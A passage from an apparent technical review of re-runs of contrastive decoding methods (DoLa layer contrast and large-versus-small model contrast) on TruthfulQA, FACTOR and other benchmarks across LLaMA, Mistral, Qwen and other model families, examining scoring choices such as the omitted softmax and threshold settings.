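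A fair test also needs a meaningless contrast, to measure how much of the gain appears when the reference carries no information. For text models, the evidence so far comes from Da Silva and colleagues, who added a constant to multiple-choice scores. That control does not work for written answers, because adding the same constant to every logit does not change which token is chosen next. Bendre and colleagues used random noise, which could work for written answers, but they tested it only on image models. Applying it to DoLa would mean replacing the earlier layer's log-probabilities with random values of the same average and spread, keeping the constraint and greedy decoding, and grading the written answers.

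The text counterpart of "Answer Yes if possible" would be a prompt that tells the model not to decline. Yin and colleagues also ask researchers to report how many correct answers a method makes incorrect, which would be just as informative for text.

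## Layer contrast re-run on other model families and larger models

With the softmax restored, DoLa still improved LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA and on the news set of FACTOR. But DoLa was developed on the LLaMA family, so this gain may not carry over to other models. Two groups have since run DoLa on ten models each, with conflicting results. Da Silva and colleagues (July 2025) found almost no gain outside LLaMA-7B. A year later, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) reported gains on nearly every model they tried in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*.

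### Ten models under one scoring rule

Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on the same ten base models that they used for the control with an added constant. They began the prompt for each TruthfulQA question with six sample questions and their correct answers, and they passed every DoLa score through the softmax.

The group searched for the best settings for each model, since these might differ. For the seven smaller models, they let DoLa pick its earlier layer from the lower half of the layers, the middle half, the upper half, or all of them. For the three large models, they tried each quarter of the layers. They ran this search at the usual plausibility threshold, α = 0.1, then kept the best range and tried α at 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Each cell below gives the score in percent under ordinary scoring, then with DoLa at its best settings.

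| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR, news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
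| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

LLaMA-7B is the only model that DoLa improved on both TruthfulQA and FACTOR. Pythia's MC1 score on TruthfulQA rose by 3.5 points, or about 29 of the 817 questions, but its FACTOR score fell by about as much. On Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo, DoLa made almost no difference to any score. A low starting score doesn't explain the two gains on TruthfulQA, because OLMo started about as low as LLaMA-7B and barely changed.

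The paper's appendix gives slightly different ordinary scores for the two 70B Llama models. By those scores, Llama 3 70B lost 1.5 points on MC1 and 2.4 on MC2, while Llama 2 70B lost 1 point on MC1 and gained 1.3 on MC2. Neither set of scores shows a substantial gain.

These numbers are biased in DoLa's favor because the group picked the settings with the highest MC1 or FACTOR accuracy on the test questions themselves. For each model and test, the group tried nine of the 24 possible settings (four ranges, then five more thresholds). The MC1 and FACTOR columns are therefore upper bounds for those nine settings, and one chosen in advance would probably score lower.

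The MC2 column shows scores at the settings with the best MC1, which can be bad for MC2, so it is not an upper bound. Qwen 2 72B did best on MC1 at α = 0.5, scoring 39.2% on MC1 and 46.0% on MC2. At α = 0.1 it scored 38.1% on MC1 and 59.7% on MC2, and its fall on MC2 was about 3 points instead of 17. Most of the 17-point fall therefore comes from how the group chose the threshold.

For seven of the ten models, DoLa's MC1 was highest with α at 0, which switches the plausibility constraint off. Three of the seven, Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo, scored within 0.3 points of their scores without DoLa on all three TruthfulQA measures at that setting, a smaller change than at any other setting.

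### Little to contrast in the earlier layers

DoLa assumes that the earlier layer supplies useful information. If the contrast leaves the scores unchanged, that suggests the layer supplied none. In the Seattle example, the wrong answer was already probable at the earlier layer, and the later layers mainly raised the probability of the right one.

Da Silva and colleagues checked this with the logit lens. On TruthfulQA questions, they recorded the probability at each layer of a token from the correct answer, a token from an incorrect answer, and the most probable token. The probabilities of the correct and incorrect tokens both stayed near zero through the early layers, then began to rise sharply at the same layer.

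Suppose that an earlier layer gives Seattle and Olympia a probability of 0.0001 each, and the final layer gives them 0.50 and 0.30. (The numbers are invented.) The ratios are 5,000 and 3,000, so Seattle still wins. After the softmax the two tokens share the probability as 62.5% to 37.5%, which is exactly the proportion of 0.50 to 0.30. More generally, if the earlier layer gives every plausible token the same probability c, then

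softmax(log p(x) − log c) = p(x)

because subtracting the same amount from every score changes nothing. DoLa then returns the model's ordinary prediction.

The search over layer ranges fits this account. For Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo, searching the lower half of the layers gave the same TruthfulQA scores, to four decimal places, as searching all of them. This would happen if DoLa always selected a layer from the lower half when one was available. DoLa selects the layer that differs most from the final one, which may be the layer with the least information about the answer. Sakai and colleagues found a similar pattern on LLaMA-7B. When DoLa could choose from layers 16 to 31 on TruthfulQA, it selected layer 16, the lowest available, more than 80% of the time.

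Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) provide related evidence in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, which does not study decoding. They applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems and found that, from about the middle of the model onwards, the top five tokens at each layer increasingly matched the final top five. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, but it did affect the current prediction. They concluded that the second half mostly refines a prediction that is already taking shape. If that holds in general, DoLa has a narrow choice of layers to contrast with the final one, because layers below the middle contain little information about the answer and layers well above it give nearly the same answer as the final layer.

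However, the same-layer rise cannot be the whole explanation, because Da Silva and colleagues describe it as common to the models they plotted, including LLaMA-7B, where DoLa worked. They also observed it in single tokens from TruthfulQA answers, while FACTOR scores whole sentences.

Their second piece of evidence is a measure they call apathy. Each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers, and apathy is meant to show how little that addition matters:

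A(r, h) = (1 + cos(r, h)) · (‖r‖ − ‖h‖)

Here r is the running list, h is what the layer adds, ‖ ‖ is a list's length as a vector, and cos is 1 when r and h point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If r has length 10 and h has length 1 in the same direction, apathy is 2 × 9 = 18. If h is as long as r, apathy is 0. Apathy seems to start climbing at the same layer where the leading tokens start to rise, and that layer varies between models. I would not rely on this much, if only because apathy goes up whenever r gets longer, and Csordás and colleagues found that the length of r grows rapidly through the layers of Llama 3.1 70B.

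Da Silva and colleagues also looked for what makes models differ, but did not find it. They tested whether the difference could be explained by how developers now train base models in two stages, the second with better text and smaller updates. For this they used OLMo, whose developers have published copies of the model from different points in training. The sharp late rise looked the same at the end of both stages, and was already there after 100 billion of OLMo's 2.75 trillion training tokens, or about 4%. This is evidence against the explanation, though the group says that testing one model is not enough to settle the question. They also compared the numbers of layers and attention heads, vocabulary sizes, activation functions and context lengths, and saw no pattern.

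The amount of training text remains a possible explanation for which models gain. The two that gained on TruthfulQA in the DoLa test, Pythia and LLaMA-7B, were trained on 300 billion and 1 trillion tokens. The other models with published figures were trained on 2 trillion or more. But two models are very few, and they differ from the rest in age and many other ways. The group says it lacked the resources for controlled experiments and presents all of these causes as hypotheses.

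Unlike the other models, Google's Gemma 2 9B already put a probability of nearly 1 on a single token in its early layers under the logit lens. The group links this to knowledge distillation, in which developers train a model to copy a larger model's predictions. They did not run DoLa on Gemma 2 9B.

### A re-run with gains on nearly every model

Sakai and colleagues tried to improve DoLa and ran the original version for comparison. They tested ten models: the four sizes of LLaMA-1, Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Microsoft's Phi-2 (2.7B). They followed the original protocol, including its method for choosing the layer range. Each cell gives the percentage score under ordinary scoring, then with DoLa.

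| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 25.3 → 34.6 | 40.4 → 56.5 | 58.2 → 61.7 | 58.3 → 62.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 30.5 | 42.7 → 59.0 | 60.7 → 62.5 | 62.5 → 66.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 30.4 → 32.0 | 47.1 → 57.7 | 62.5 → 63.5 | 68.3 → 69.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 33.3 | 46.5 → 58.7 | 62.8 → 63.5 | 72.1 → 70.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 31.5 → 36.8 | 47.5 → 57.7 | 74.0 → 74.8 | 60.5 → 63.3 |
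| Mistral 7B | 30.8 → 35.1 | 48.0 → 56.3 | 75.9 → 75.9 | 60.6 → 64.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.6 → 35.6 | 49.1 → 57.4 | 75.6 → 75.9 | 63.9 → 67.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.5 → 34.3 | 44.5 → 55.9 | 68.9 → 69.4 | 56.5 → 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.1 → 34.3 | 42.6 → 3.0 | 67.7 → 46.5 | 52.4 → 40.4 |
| Phi-2 | 28.5 → 33.4 | 42.8 → 55.5 | 57.8 → 61.7 | 54.6 → 58.5 |

MC1 rose on all ten models and MC2 on nine, by 8 to 16 points. The exception is Gemma 2 2B, whose MC2 of 3.0% is probably a computing fault, because its MC1 and MC3 both rose. The program calculates MC2 by raising e to the power of each answer's total score, and when totals are in the high hundreds, positive or negative, the results are too large or too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. Gemma 2 2B's scores also collapsed on FACTOR, which fits the odd behaviour of the larger Gemma 2 model under the logit lens.

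The new method keeps DoLa's contrast but picks the earlier layer using attention weights, which set how much each earlier token counts. One rule picks the layer whose attention weights differ most from the final layer's. Another picks the layer with the highest attention entropy, and a third picks the layer with the lowest. Entropy is −Σ a(i) log a(i), where a(i) is the weight on token i. It is high when attention is spread over many tokens and low when it falls on a few.

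On LLaMA-7B, the lowest-entropy rule scored higher than DoLa on MC2 (62.8% against 56.5%) and slightly lower on MC1. On Mistral, the highest-entropy and lowest-entropy rules both scored 35.0% on MC1, 56.3% on MC2 and 29.9% on MC3, and DoLa's own rule was within 0.1 points of them. Since opposite rules for choosing a layer gave the same scores on Mistral, the choice of layer can hardly explain the gain there.

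### Scoring as an explanation for the disagreement

Both studies test Mistral 7B. Their scores with ordinary decoding nearly agree, as do their FACTOR results, but their TruthfulQA results with DoLa differ widely.

| Mistral 7B | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR, news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Da Silva and colleagues, ordinary scoring | 31.6 | 48.1 | 23.9 | 75.8 |
| The same, DoLa with softmax | 31.6 | 48.2 | 23.9 | 76.2 |
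| The same, DoLa without softmax | 33.5 | 62.8 | 31.8 | not given |
| Sakai and colleagues, ordinary scoring | 30.8 | 48.0 | 25.6 | 75.9 |
| The same, DoLa | 35.1 | 56.3 | 29.9 | 75.9 |

Leaving out the softmax creates the bias towards longer answers, and it can raise scores even when the earlier layer is uninformative. In the example above, where the earlier layer gives every plausible token a probability of 0.0001, each token's raw score is its ordinary log-probability plus 9.2. The softmax removes the 9.2. Without the softmax, DoLa is equivalent to the control that added a constant to every token, which raised TruthfulQA scores on small models.

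Chuang and colleagues explain in their appendix that the original protocol leaves out the softmax only for the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, because doing so gave better scores. The appendix also reports that LLaMA-7B's MC2 was 63.8% without the softmax and 52.2% with it. The second figure is almost the same as the 52.0% that Da Silva and colleagues later got.

Da Silva and colleagues obtained that match, 52.0%, with the plausibility constraint switched off. They scored far lower at α = 0.1, the value Chuang and colleagues report using. Chuang and colleagues apparently did not apply the threshold when they scored TruthfulQA answers, although their paper says they did.

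Chuang's *Code for the paper "DoLa"* has separate scripts for TruthfulQA and FACTOR and, according to its instructions, supports only LLaMA-1. Anyone who wants to test Mistral or Gemma has to adapt it, and a group that adapted the TruthfulQA script would presumably inherit its scoring. Sakai and colleagues say that they used DoLa's protocol. They print the formula with the softmax, but the original paper did too and then dropped the softmax for TruthfulQA, so the printed formula doesn't show whether Sakai and colleagues kept it for that test.

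Their numbers do not quite match either version of the scoring. On all four sizes of LLaMA-1, their DoLa scores are 5 to 7 points below the original ones on MC2 and about 2 points above them on MC1. On Mistral, their MC2 falls between the results with and without the softmax. Some other detail of the scoring must therefore differ too. The missing softmax is still the most likely reason for most of the disagreement, since the two studies' results agree on FACTOR, where the original protocol keeps the softmax, and differ on the one test where it does not. Re-running the same ten models with the softmax would take little compute and would settle the question.

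Until then, the TruthfulQA gains in the 2026 study are poor evidence that DoLa works on newer models.

### What remains on FACTOR

The FACTOR results are better evidence. Three separate studies measured LLaMA-7B's gain on the news set at 3.7, 4.1 and 3.5 points, so the gain has replicated. On the same set, both re-runs found no gain for Mistral, and Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each gained 0.3 points.

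Results were more favourable on the Wikipedia set, which only Sakai and colleagues re-ran. Mistral gained 4.0 points, Llama 3.1 8B gained 3.5 and Llama 3.2 3B gained 5.1. With 2,994 passages, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. There may be a similar split in the original paper, where Chuang and colleagues reported that MPT-7B gained 3.3 points on Wikipedia and 1.1 on news.

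The most likely explanation for the split is how well each model does without DoLa. Mistral gets 76% of the news passages right under ordinary scoring but only 61% of the Wikipedia ones. Across the original paper and both re-runs, no model that started above 66% on either set gained more than about 1 point on that set. Most of those that started lower gained between 1 and 5 points, but Pythia and Gemma 2 2B started low and their scores fell. If this pattern holds, DoLa helps on FACTOR mainly where a model is still weak, and its gains should shrink as models improve.

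The clearest disagreement with the original paper is for LLaMA-65B on the Wikipedia set. The original paper reported a rise from 72.2% to 72.4%, while Sakai and colleagues found a fall from 72.1% to 70.4%, a loss of about 50 passages. All three attention rules also lowered the score. Within the LLaMA-1 family, the gain shrank as model size increased, from 3.8 points at 7B to 3.7, 0.7 and finally −1.7 at 65B.

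The group ran the 33B and 65B models with weights compressed to 8 bits because memory was limited. Compression barely changed the ordinary scores. It could still disturb a method that depends on small differences between layers, but the compressed 33B model gained 0.7 points, close to the 0.8 in the original paper. Compression could have a harmful effect only at 65B, though the results show no sign of one.

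### Choosing the layers and the threshold

DoLa requires choosing a range of candidate layers, and the best range depends on both the model and the test. For LLaMA-1, the highest layers work best on TruthfulQA and the lowest on FACTOR. Sakai and colleagues found the same for Phi-2, but the reverse was true for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 7B did best with the upper half on both tests, while Mistral, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B did best with the lower half on both. Layer count doesn't predict the best range either, since Mistral and LLaMA-7B both have 32 layers but did best with different ranges on TruthfulQA.

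A poor choice of layers to contrast can lower scores substantially. In the search by Da Silva and colleagues, LLaMA-7B scored 58.5% on FACTOR's news set with ordinary scoring, 62.5% with the lower half of the layers and 53.7% with the upper half. Qwen 2 7B scored 69.3% with ordinary scoring, 67.8% with the lower half and 50.3% with the upper half. Qwen 2 72B scored 82.2% with ordinary scoring, and 80.8%, 80.1%, 70.6% and 61.9% with the four quarters of the layers, from lowest to highest.

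Changing the range of layers DoLa uses moved FACTOR scores by about a point at most for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral, OLMo and Llama 3 70B. The group says that results were very similar across the ranges, but this is not true of the other five models, which lost many points with the wrong layers. Only LLaMA-7B gained more than about a point with the right ones.

The threshold α matters as much. The table gives MC1 and then MC2 for six of the models, each with its best layer range.

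| Model | Ordinary | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.5 / 43.4 | 28.9 / 43.9 | 26.0 / 43.6 | 26.0 / 47.6 | 24.0 / 51.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.0 / 48.8 | 31.7 / 48.8 | 29.1 / 51.3 | 24.5 / 50.0 | 23.9 / 48.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6 / 48.1 | 31.6 / 48.2 | 29.9 / 48.4 | 28.5 / 51.7 | 27.3 / 53.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 25.1 / 39.6 | 25.1 / 39.5 | 24.4 / 41.8 | 24.0 / 47.6 | 24.1 / 50.7 |
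| Llama 3 70B | 36.8 / 58.2 | 35.4 / 55.8 | 28.4 / 51.1 | 23.4 / 48.6 | 22.0 / 47.4 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44.2 / 62.6 | 33.3 / 57.7 | 38.1 / 59.7 | 39.2 / 46.0 | 36.7 / 44.8 |

MC1 mostly falls as the threshold rises. On MC2, all ten models score between 45% and 56% at α = 0.9, although their ordinary scores range from 37% to 63%. The weak models appear to improve and the strong ones to get worse.

A likely reason is that a strict threshold heavily penalises any answer containing an unexpected word. One answer then takes nearly all the probability, so the question scores close to 0 or 1 depending on whether that answer is true. OLMo's MC2 rose 11 points but its MC1 fell, so a paper that reported only MC2 would make the result look like a success.

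On FACTOR, a high threshold α lowered every model's score. Llama 3 70B fell from 85.7% at α = 0.1 to 75.6% at α = 0.9. Only Pythia did very badly at α = 0, scoring 28.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

To choose settings properly, a user needs labelled questions that resemble the real ones. Chuang and colleagues limited DoLa's search to two to four runs by testing only two to four layer ranges per model. They used two ranges for LLaMA-7B but four for MPT-7B, although both models have the same number of layers.

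A simpler version of DoLa uses one fixed earlier layer, which takes 16 to 40 runs to tune. On FACTOR it was slightly better than DoLa in seven of eight cases. But the best fixed layer can differ widely between samples of the same dataset. For LLaMA-65B, the best layer was 36 on one half of TruthfulQA and 72 on the other, and the resulting MC1 was below that of ordinary decoding. On school mathematics problems, the best layers for two random samples from the same dataset were 10 and 2.

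Picking the earlier layer at random substantially lowered the larger models' scores. LLaMA-13B, for example, fell from 62.6% to 54.8% on Wikipedia. At 7B, however, a random layer beat ordinary scoring by 1.0 point on Wikipedia and 1.7 on news, so between a quarter and a half of DoLa's gain at that size did not depend on its rule for choosing the layer.

Small changes in the rule also change which questions a model gets right. Sakai and colleagues compared DoLa with their highest-entropy rule on LLaMA-33B. Both rules were right on 150 questions, DoLa alone on 111, and the highest-entropy rule alone on 87. The totals differ by only 24 questions, but on 198 questions one rule was right and the other wrong. A user would notice those changes more than the small difference in the average.

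DoLa adds a modest amount of running time. It took 6% longer per token than greedy decoding on LLaMA-7B in the original paper, and 24% longer per question in the 2026 study.

### The largest and newest models tested

The largest model in any of these re-runs is Qwen 2 72B, from 2024. DoLa did not improve its score on FACTOR and lowered its score on TruthfulQA. The largest model in the 2026 study is LLaMA-65B, from 2023, and the newest models in that study are small ones from 2024.

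Open-weight models have grown a great deal since. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model released in February 2026. It has 397 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Nobody appears to have published an independent re-run of DoLa on this or any other open-weight model released in 2026. Outside researchers cannot run the test on closed models because DoLa needs access to the layers.

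The existing results give little reason to expect a large gain on such models. With the softmax in place, none of the three largest models gained on MC1. On FACTOR, the largest rise in either re-run for a model with at least 65 billion parameters was 1.0 point, for Llama 3 70B on the news set. That is about ten of 1,036 passages, and it came from the best of nine settings. The original paper reported a rise of 2.6 points for LLaMA-65B on the same set, but the 2026 re-run found 0.7.

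## Contrast between a large and a small model, tested again

Model contrast is older than layer contrast, but researchers have re-tested it on factual questions less often. A group that wants to re-run DoLa needs only one model, while model contrast also requires a suitable weaker one, which can be hard to find. The two main comparisons both used Llama models. Chuang and colleagues ran model contrast on LLaMA-1 as a rival to DoLa, and Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, compared fourteen decoding methods on Llama 2. (This is a different Shi from the one who led the work on context contrast.)

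### What the smaller model must provide

The two models must share a vocabulary, so that token number 5,000 stands for the same piece of text in both. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of the method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "works with any model pair" among the method's advantages, but this is true only of pairs with the same vocabulary. Llama 3 has a different vocabulary from Llama 2, so a small model that shares a vocabulary with one cannot be paired with the other.

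Li and colleagues found that the small model should also be much weaker. Their two OPT models differed in size by a factor of about 100. The smallest LLaMA-1 model has 7 billion parameters, so a tester who stays within that family can contrast the 13B model only with one about half its size.

Most later versions also weight the contrast by a strength β, as context contrast does, and the choice of β can change the answer. As an invented example, suppose the large model gives Seattle a probability of 0.50 and Olympia 0.30 as the capital of Washington State, while the small model gives them 0.40 and 0.05. Olympia overtakes Seattle once β passes about 0.33, so a tester would get the wrong capital with β = 0.3 and the right one with β = 0.5.

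Contrasting a chat model with its own base model is convenient because the two usually share a vocabulary, but it is a poor way to bring out facts. Most of the difference between them is not factual knowledge, and the contrast cancels out the knowledge they share. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses such a pair to separate the ability to follow instructions from the knowledge that a model gained in its original training.

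Closed models are even harder to test, because the tester needs the scores of every plausible token from both models. Shi, Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the public interfaces to ChatGPT and GPT-4 let users adjust only the temperature and the top-p threshold.

### Model contrast against DoLa on LLaMA-1

Chuang and colleagues used LLaMA-7B as the small model for the 13B, 33B and 65B models. Model contrast barely changed the multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA. MC2 fell by 2.3 points at 13B, rose by 2.3 at 33B and stayed level at 65B. DoLa scored far higher on MC2, but the length bias affects its scores, so FACTOR and the written answers allow a fairer comparison.

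On FACTOR, model contrast raised four of the six scores, by 1.0 to 1.8 points, and lowered the other two by less than a point. DoLa raised all six. Model contrast did better than DoLa only once, on the Wikipedia set at 33B, scoring 71.3% to DoLa's 70.3%.

In the written answers, LLaMA-33B replied "I have no comment" to 62.7% of the questions with model contrast, up from 38.1% with greedy decoding. The prompt for this test mentions that reply as an option. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the 33B model follows the prompt better than the 7B model does, so subtracting the 7B model's scores favours the reply. This seems likely. A general weakness of the contrast is that it amplifies anything the large model does more than the small one, whether or not it has to do with facts.

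The table gives each result in percent. The last column is an estimate explained below it.

| Model | Decoding | True | Informative | "I have no comment" | Both, as reported | Both, estimated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13B | Greedy | 38.8 | 93.6 | 6.7 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| 13B | Model contrast | 55.3 | 80.2 | 20.3 | 44.4 | 35.5 |
| 13B | DoLa | 48.8 | 94.9 | 2.1 | 44.6 | 43.7 |
| 33B | Greedy | 62.5 | 69.0 | 38.1 | 31.7 | 31.5 |
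| 33B | Model contrast | 81.5 | 45.0 | 62.7 | 36.7 | 26.5 |
| 33B | DoLa | 56.4 | 92.4 | 8.2 | 49.1 | 48.8 |
| 65B | Greedy | 50.2 | 84.5 | 19.1 | 34.8 | 34.7 |
| 65B | Model contrast | 75.0 | 57.9 | 44.6 | 43.4 | 32.9 |
| 65B | DoLa | 54.3 | 94.7 | 4.8 | 49.2 | 49.0 |

The reported combined scores for model contrast seem to be calculated differently from the others. All three equal the true share multiplied by the informative share (at 33B, 0.815 × 0.450 = 0.367). That product is too high when many answers are true only because they are refusals. The greedy and DoLa scores are lower than their products and look like a direct count of the answers that were both true and informative.

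If every uninformative answer is true, as a refusal is, the share of answers that are both true and informative equals the true share minus the uninformative share. This estimate is within a point of the reported score in all six greedy and DoLa rows. For model contrast, it gives 35.5% at 13B, 26.5% at 33B and 32.9% at 65B. That is about 3 points above greedy decoding at 13B, but about 5 below at 33B and 2 below at 65B, so most of the method's apparent success on written answers disappears.

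Model contrast also lowered accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. Accuracy fell from 66.6% to 60.3% for the 13B model and from 69.9% to 66.7% for the 33B model, while the 65B model stayed at 70.5%. Chuang and colleagues argue that the 7B model can already reason to some extent, so subtracting its scores also removes some of the large model's reasoning.

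They tried to strengthen model contrast with smaller partners, from 7B down to 1.3B, from OpenLLaMA and Sheared-LLaMA, two families from other developers. They tested these only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 1.3B model worked best, which fits the earlier finding that a wide gap helps. But most of its scores only matched ordinary decoding, and none beat DoLa. They did not test the smaller partners on TruthfulQA or FACTOR, so model contrast might have done better on facts with a weaker partner.

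### Fourteen methods on Llama 2

Shi, Yang and colleagues had a better small model available in TinyLlama-1.1B, a base model that splits text into the same tokens as Llama 2. They paired it with the base and chat versions of Llama 2, kept the plausibility threshold at 0.1 and tried five contrast strengths from 0.1 to 0.9. For DoLa, they tried two layer ranges per model. The tasks covered coding, mathematics, summarization, translation, commonsense questions, open-ended text generation and, for the chat model only, biographies and general instructions.

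The biographies test facts most directly. The FActScore benchmark breaks a model's biographies of 500 people into single statements and measures the share that retrieved sources support. The table gives scores for the 7B models, with a dash where the group ran no test. The summary scores measure overlap with a human-written summary, and the instruction scores are win rates against an older OpenAI model.

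| Task | Base, greedy | Base, model contrast | Base, DoLa | Chat, greedy | Chat, model contrast | Chat, DoLa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies (FActScore) | – | – | – | 44.7 | 46.1 | 36.4 |
| StrategyQA | 60.8 | 63.7 | 61.9 | 59.9 | 60.2 | 59.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 62.9 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 52.7 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 26.5 | 22.1 |
| News summaries (XSUM) | 27.2 | 27.4 | 25.9 | 16.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 |
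| Instructions (AlpacaEval) | – | – | – | 76.4 | 81.2 | 55.4 |

Model contrast improved the biographies by 1.4 points over greedy decoding. That gain is small, given that it comes from the best of five contrast strengths and greedy decoding has no setting to tune. Five other methods did better, including two random sampling methods. The best was beam search, at 47.8, which keeps several of the most probable sequences and uses no second model. Nothing in these results suggests that the small model supplied information about which statements were true.

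On general instructions, however, model contrast had the highest win rate of all fourteen methods. It may well make a chat model's answers more appealing without making them much more accurate.

On the chat model, DoLa's biographies were 8.4 points less accurate than those from greedy decoding, and its summaries overlapped with the human ones about half as much as the greedy summaries did. When the group read the outputs, they found that DoLa often failed to end its answers properly, so some of the lost accuracy may come from text that ran on after the answer should have stopped.

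### Why the chat models gained less

The choice of decoding method mattered less for the chat models than for the base models. Shi, Yang and colleagues measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the fourteen methods' scores by their mean. On GSM8K, this ratio was 23% for the 7B base model and 6% for its chat version, and at 70B it was 12% and 2%. Some of the difference has little to do with contrastive decoding, because random sampling did very badly on the base models and widened the spread of their scores.

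Model contrast alone shows the same pattern. Its gain over greedy decoding on GSM8K grew with the size of the base model, from 3.3 points at 7B to 4.6 at 13B and 6.5 at 70B. The gains were smaller for the chat models, at 1.7, 2.1 and 0.3 points for the same sizes.

One explanation is that the chat model is more confident. The group measured the entropy of next-token predictions, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. On GSM8K, it was 1.05 for the 7B base model and 0.27 for the chat model. Confidence matters especially for contrast because the plausibility constraint leaves only one token when the large model is very sure of it, so the small model's predictions have no effect. The group also points out that chat models repeat themselves less, which leaves less of the repetition that contrast was good at fixing.

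However, DoLa's failure to end its answers shows that a chat model can still lose a lot from an unsuitable method.

### Sensitivity to the contrast strength

The best strength varied between tasks. For the 7B base model it was 0.1 on summaries and translation, 0.3 on mathematics and code, 0.7 on StrategyQA and 0.9 on open-ended text. For the chat model it was 0.1 on StrategyQA. The best strength for the biographies was 0.9, the highest value tried, so a higher one might have done better.

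Shi, Yang and colleagues also tested how well the methods work when a user has to choose one strength for all tasks. They expressed each score as a percentage of the best score any method reached on that task, then averaged across tasks. With the strength chosen separately for each task, model contrast averaged 92.9 on the 7B base model. With the best single strength, 0.3, it averaged 83.5, a larger drop than for any other method except temperature sampling. Greedy decoding averaged 78.5, mainly because it repeats itself in open-ended text.

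With the best single strength, the chat model's average fell from 92.8 to 89.4, compared with 87.9 for greedy decoding, so it kept only about a third of its advantage. That strength was chosen by comparing results on the same tasks, so the gain might be smaller on a new kind of question.

The study also tested twelve methods on thirteen models outside the main Llama 2 set, including versions of Mistral, Qwen, MPT and Llama 3. It left out model contrast and DoLa, the two methods said to improve factuality or coherence by contrasting parts of a model family. The group explained that it was hard to find a small model to pair with each large model and to choose DoLa's layers.

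### Llama 3 and Qwen3

Small partner models now exist for some newer families. In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) aimed for speed and paired Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B with Qwen3 1.7B, and Llama 3.3 70B with Llama 3.1 8B. A small model saves less time than its size suggests, since the 1B Llama took 3.8 milliseconds per step and the 8B one took 7.0. On Llama 3, ordinary decoding ran about 1.3 times as fast as model contrast.

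Speculative decoding made model contrast 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast on average for the 8B models, without changing the distribution of its outputs. In this method, a very small program drafts several tokens and the full models check them together. Slowness is therefore a weaker objection to model contrast now, although ordinary decoding also speeds up with this method and remains faster.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far the two models disagreed about the token that the contrast chose, pooling results from GSM8K and MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The two models' probabilities for that token were within a factor of about 1.3 of each other at 64% of positions, and within a factor of 2.7 at 81%. At a strength of 0.5, a factor of 2.7 multiplies a token's weight by only 1.6. So the contrast has little effect at most steps, and any benefit must come from the minority where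 the models differ sharply. Those could be the steps that contain facts, but the group did not check.

Their accuracy tests do not establish whether the contrast helps. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 questions each from GSM8K and MMLU at eleven contrast strengths from 0 to 1, to confirm that the faster method matched ordinary model contrast. They published the results as curves and gave no number for any gain over greedy decoding.

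A brief search for 2025 and 2026 papers found none that reports scores for model contrast on a factual benchmark with Llama 3 or Qwen3, though one may exist. *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation* (2025) replaces the single small model with several, but it uses GPT-2 XL and OPT-13B as the large models and tests coherence, diversity and style. *PruneCD* (2025) is meant to improve factuality, but it replaces the small model with a copy of the large model that has some layers removed.

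## Layer contrast on instruction-tuned models

Da Silva and colleagues re-ran DoLa on base models, but most people use instruction-tuned ones. Tuning tends to make a model more confident, and layer contrast can change little when one token holds nearly all the probability. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that tuned models give far more wrong answers with near certainty, and that layer contrast removes few of them.

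### Wrong answers given with near certainty

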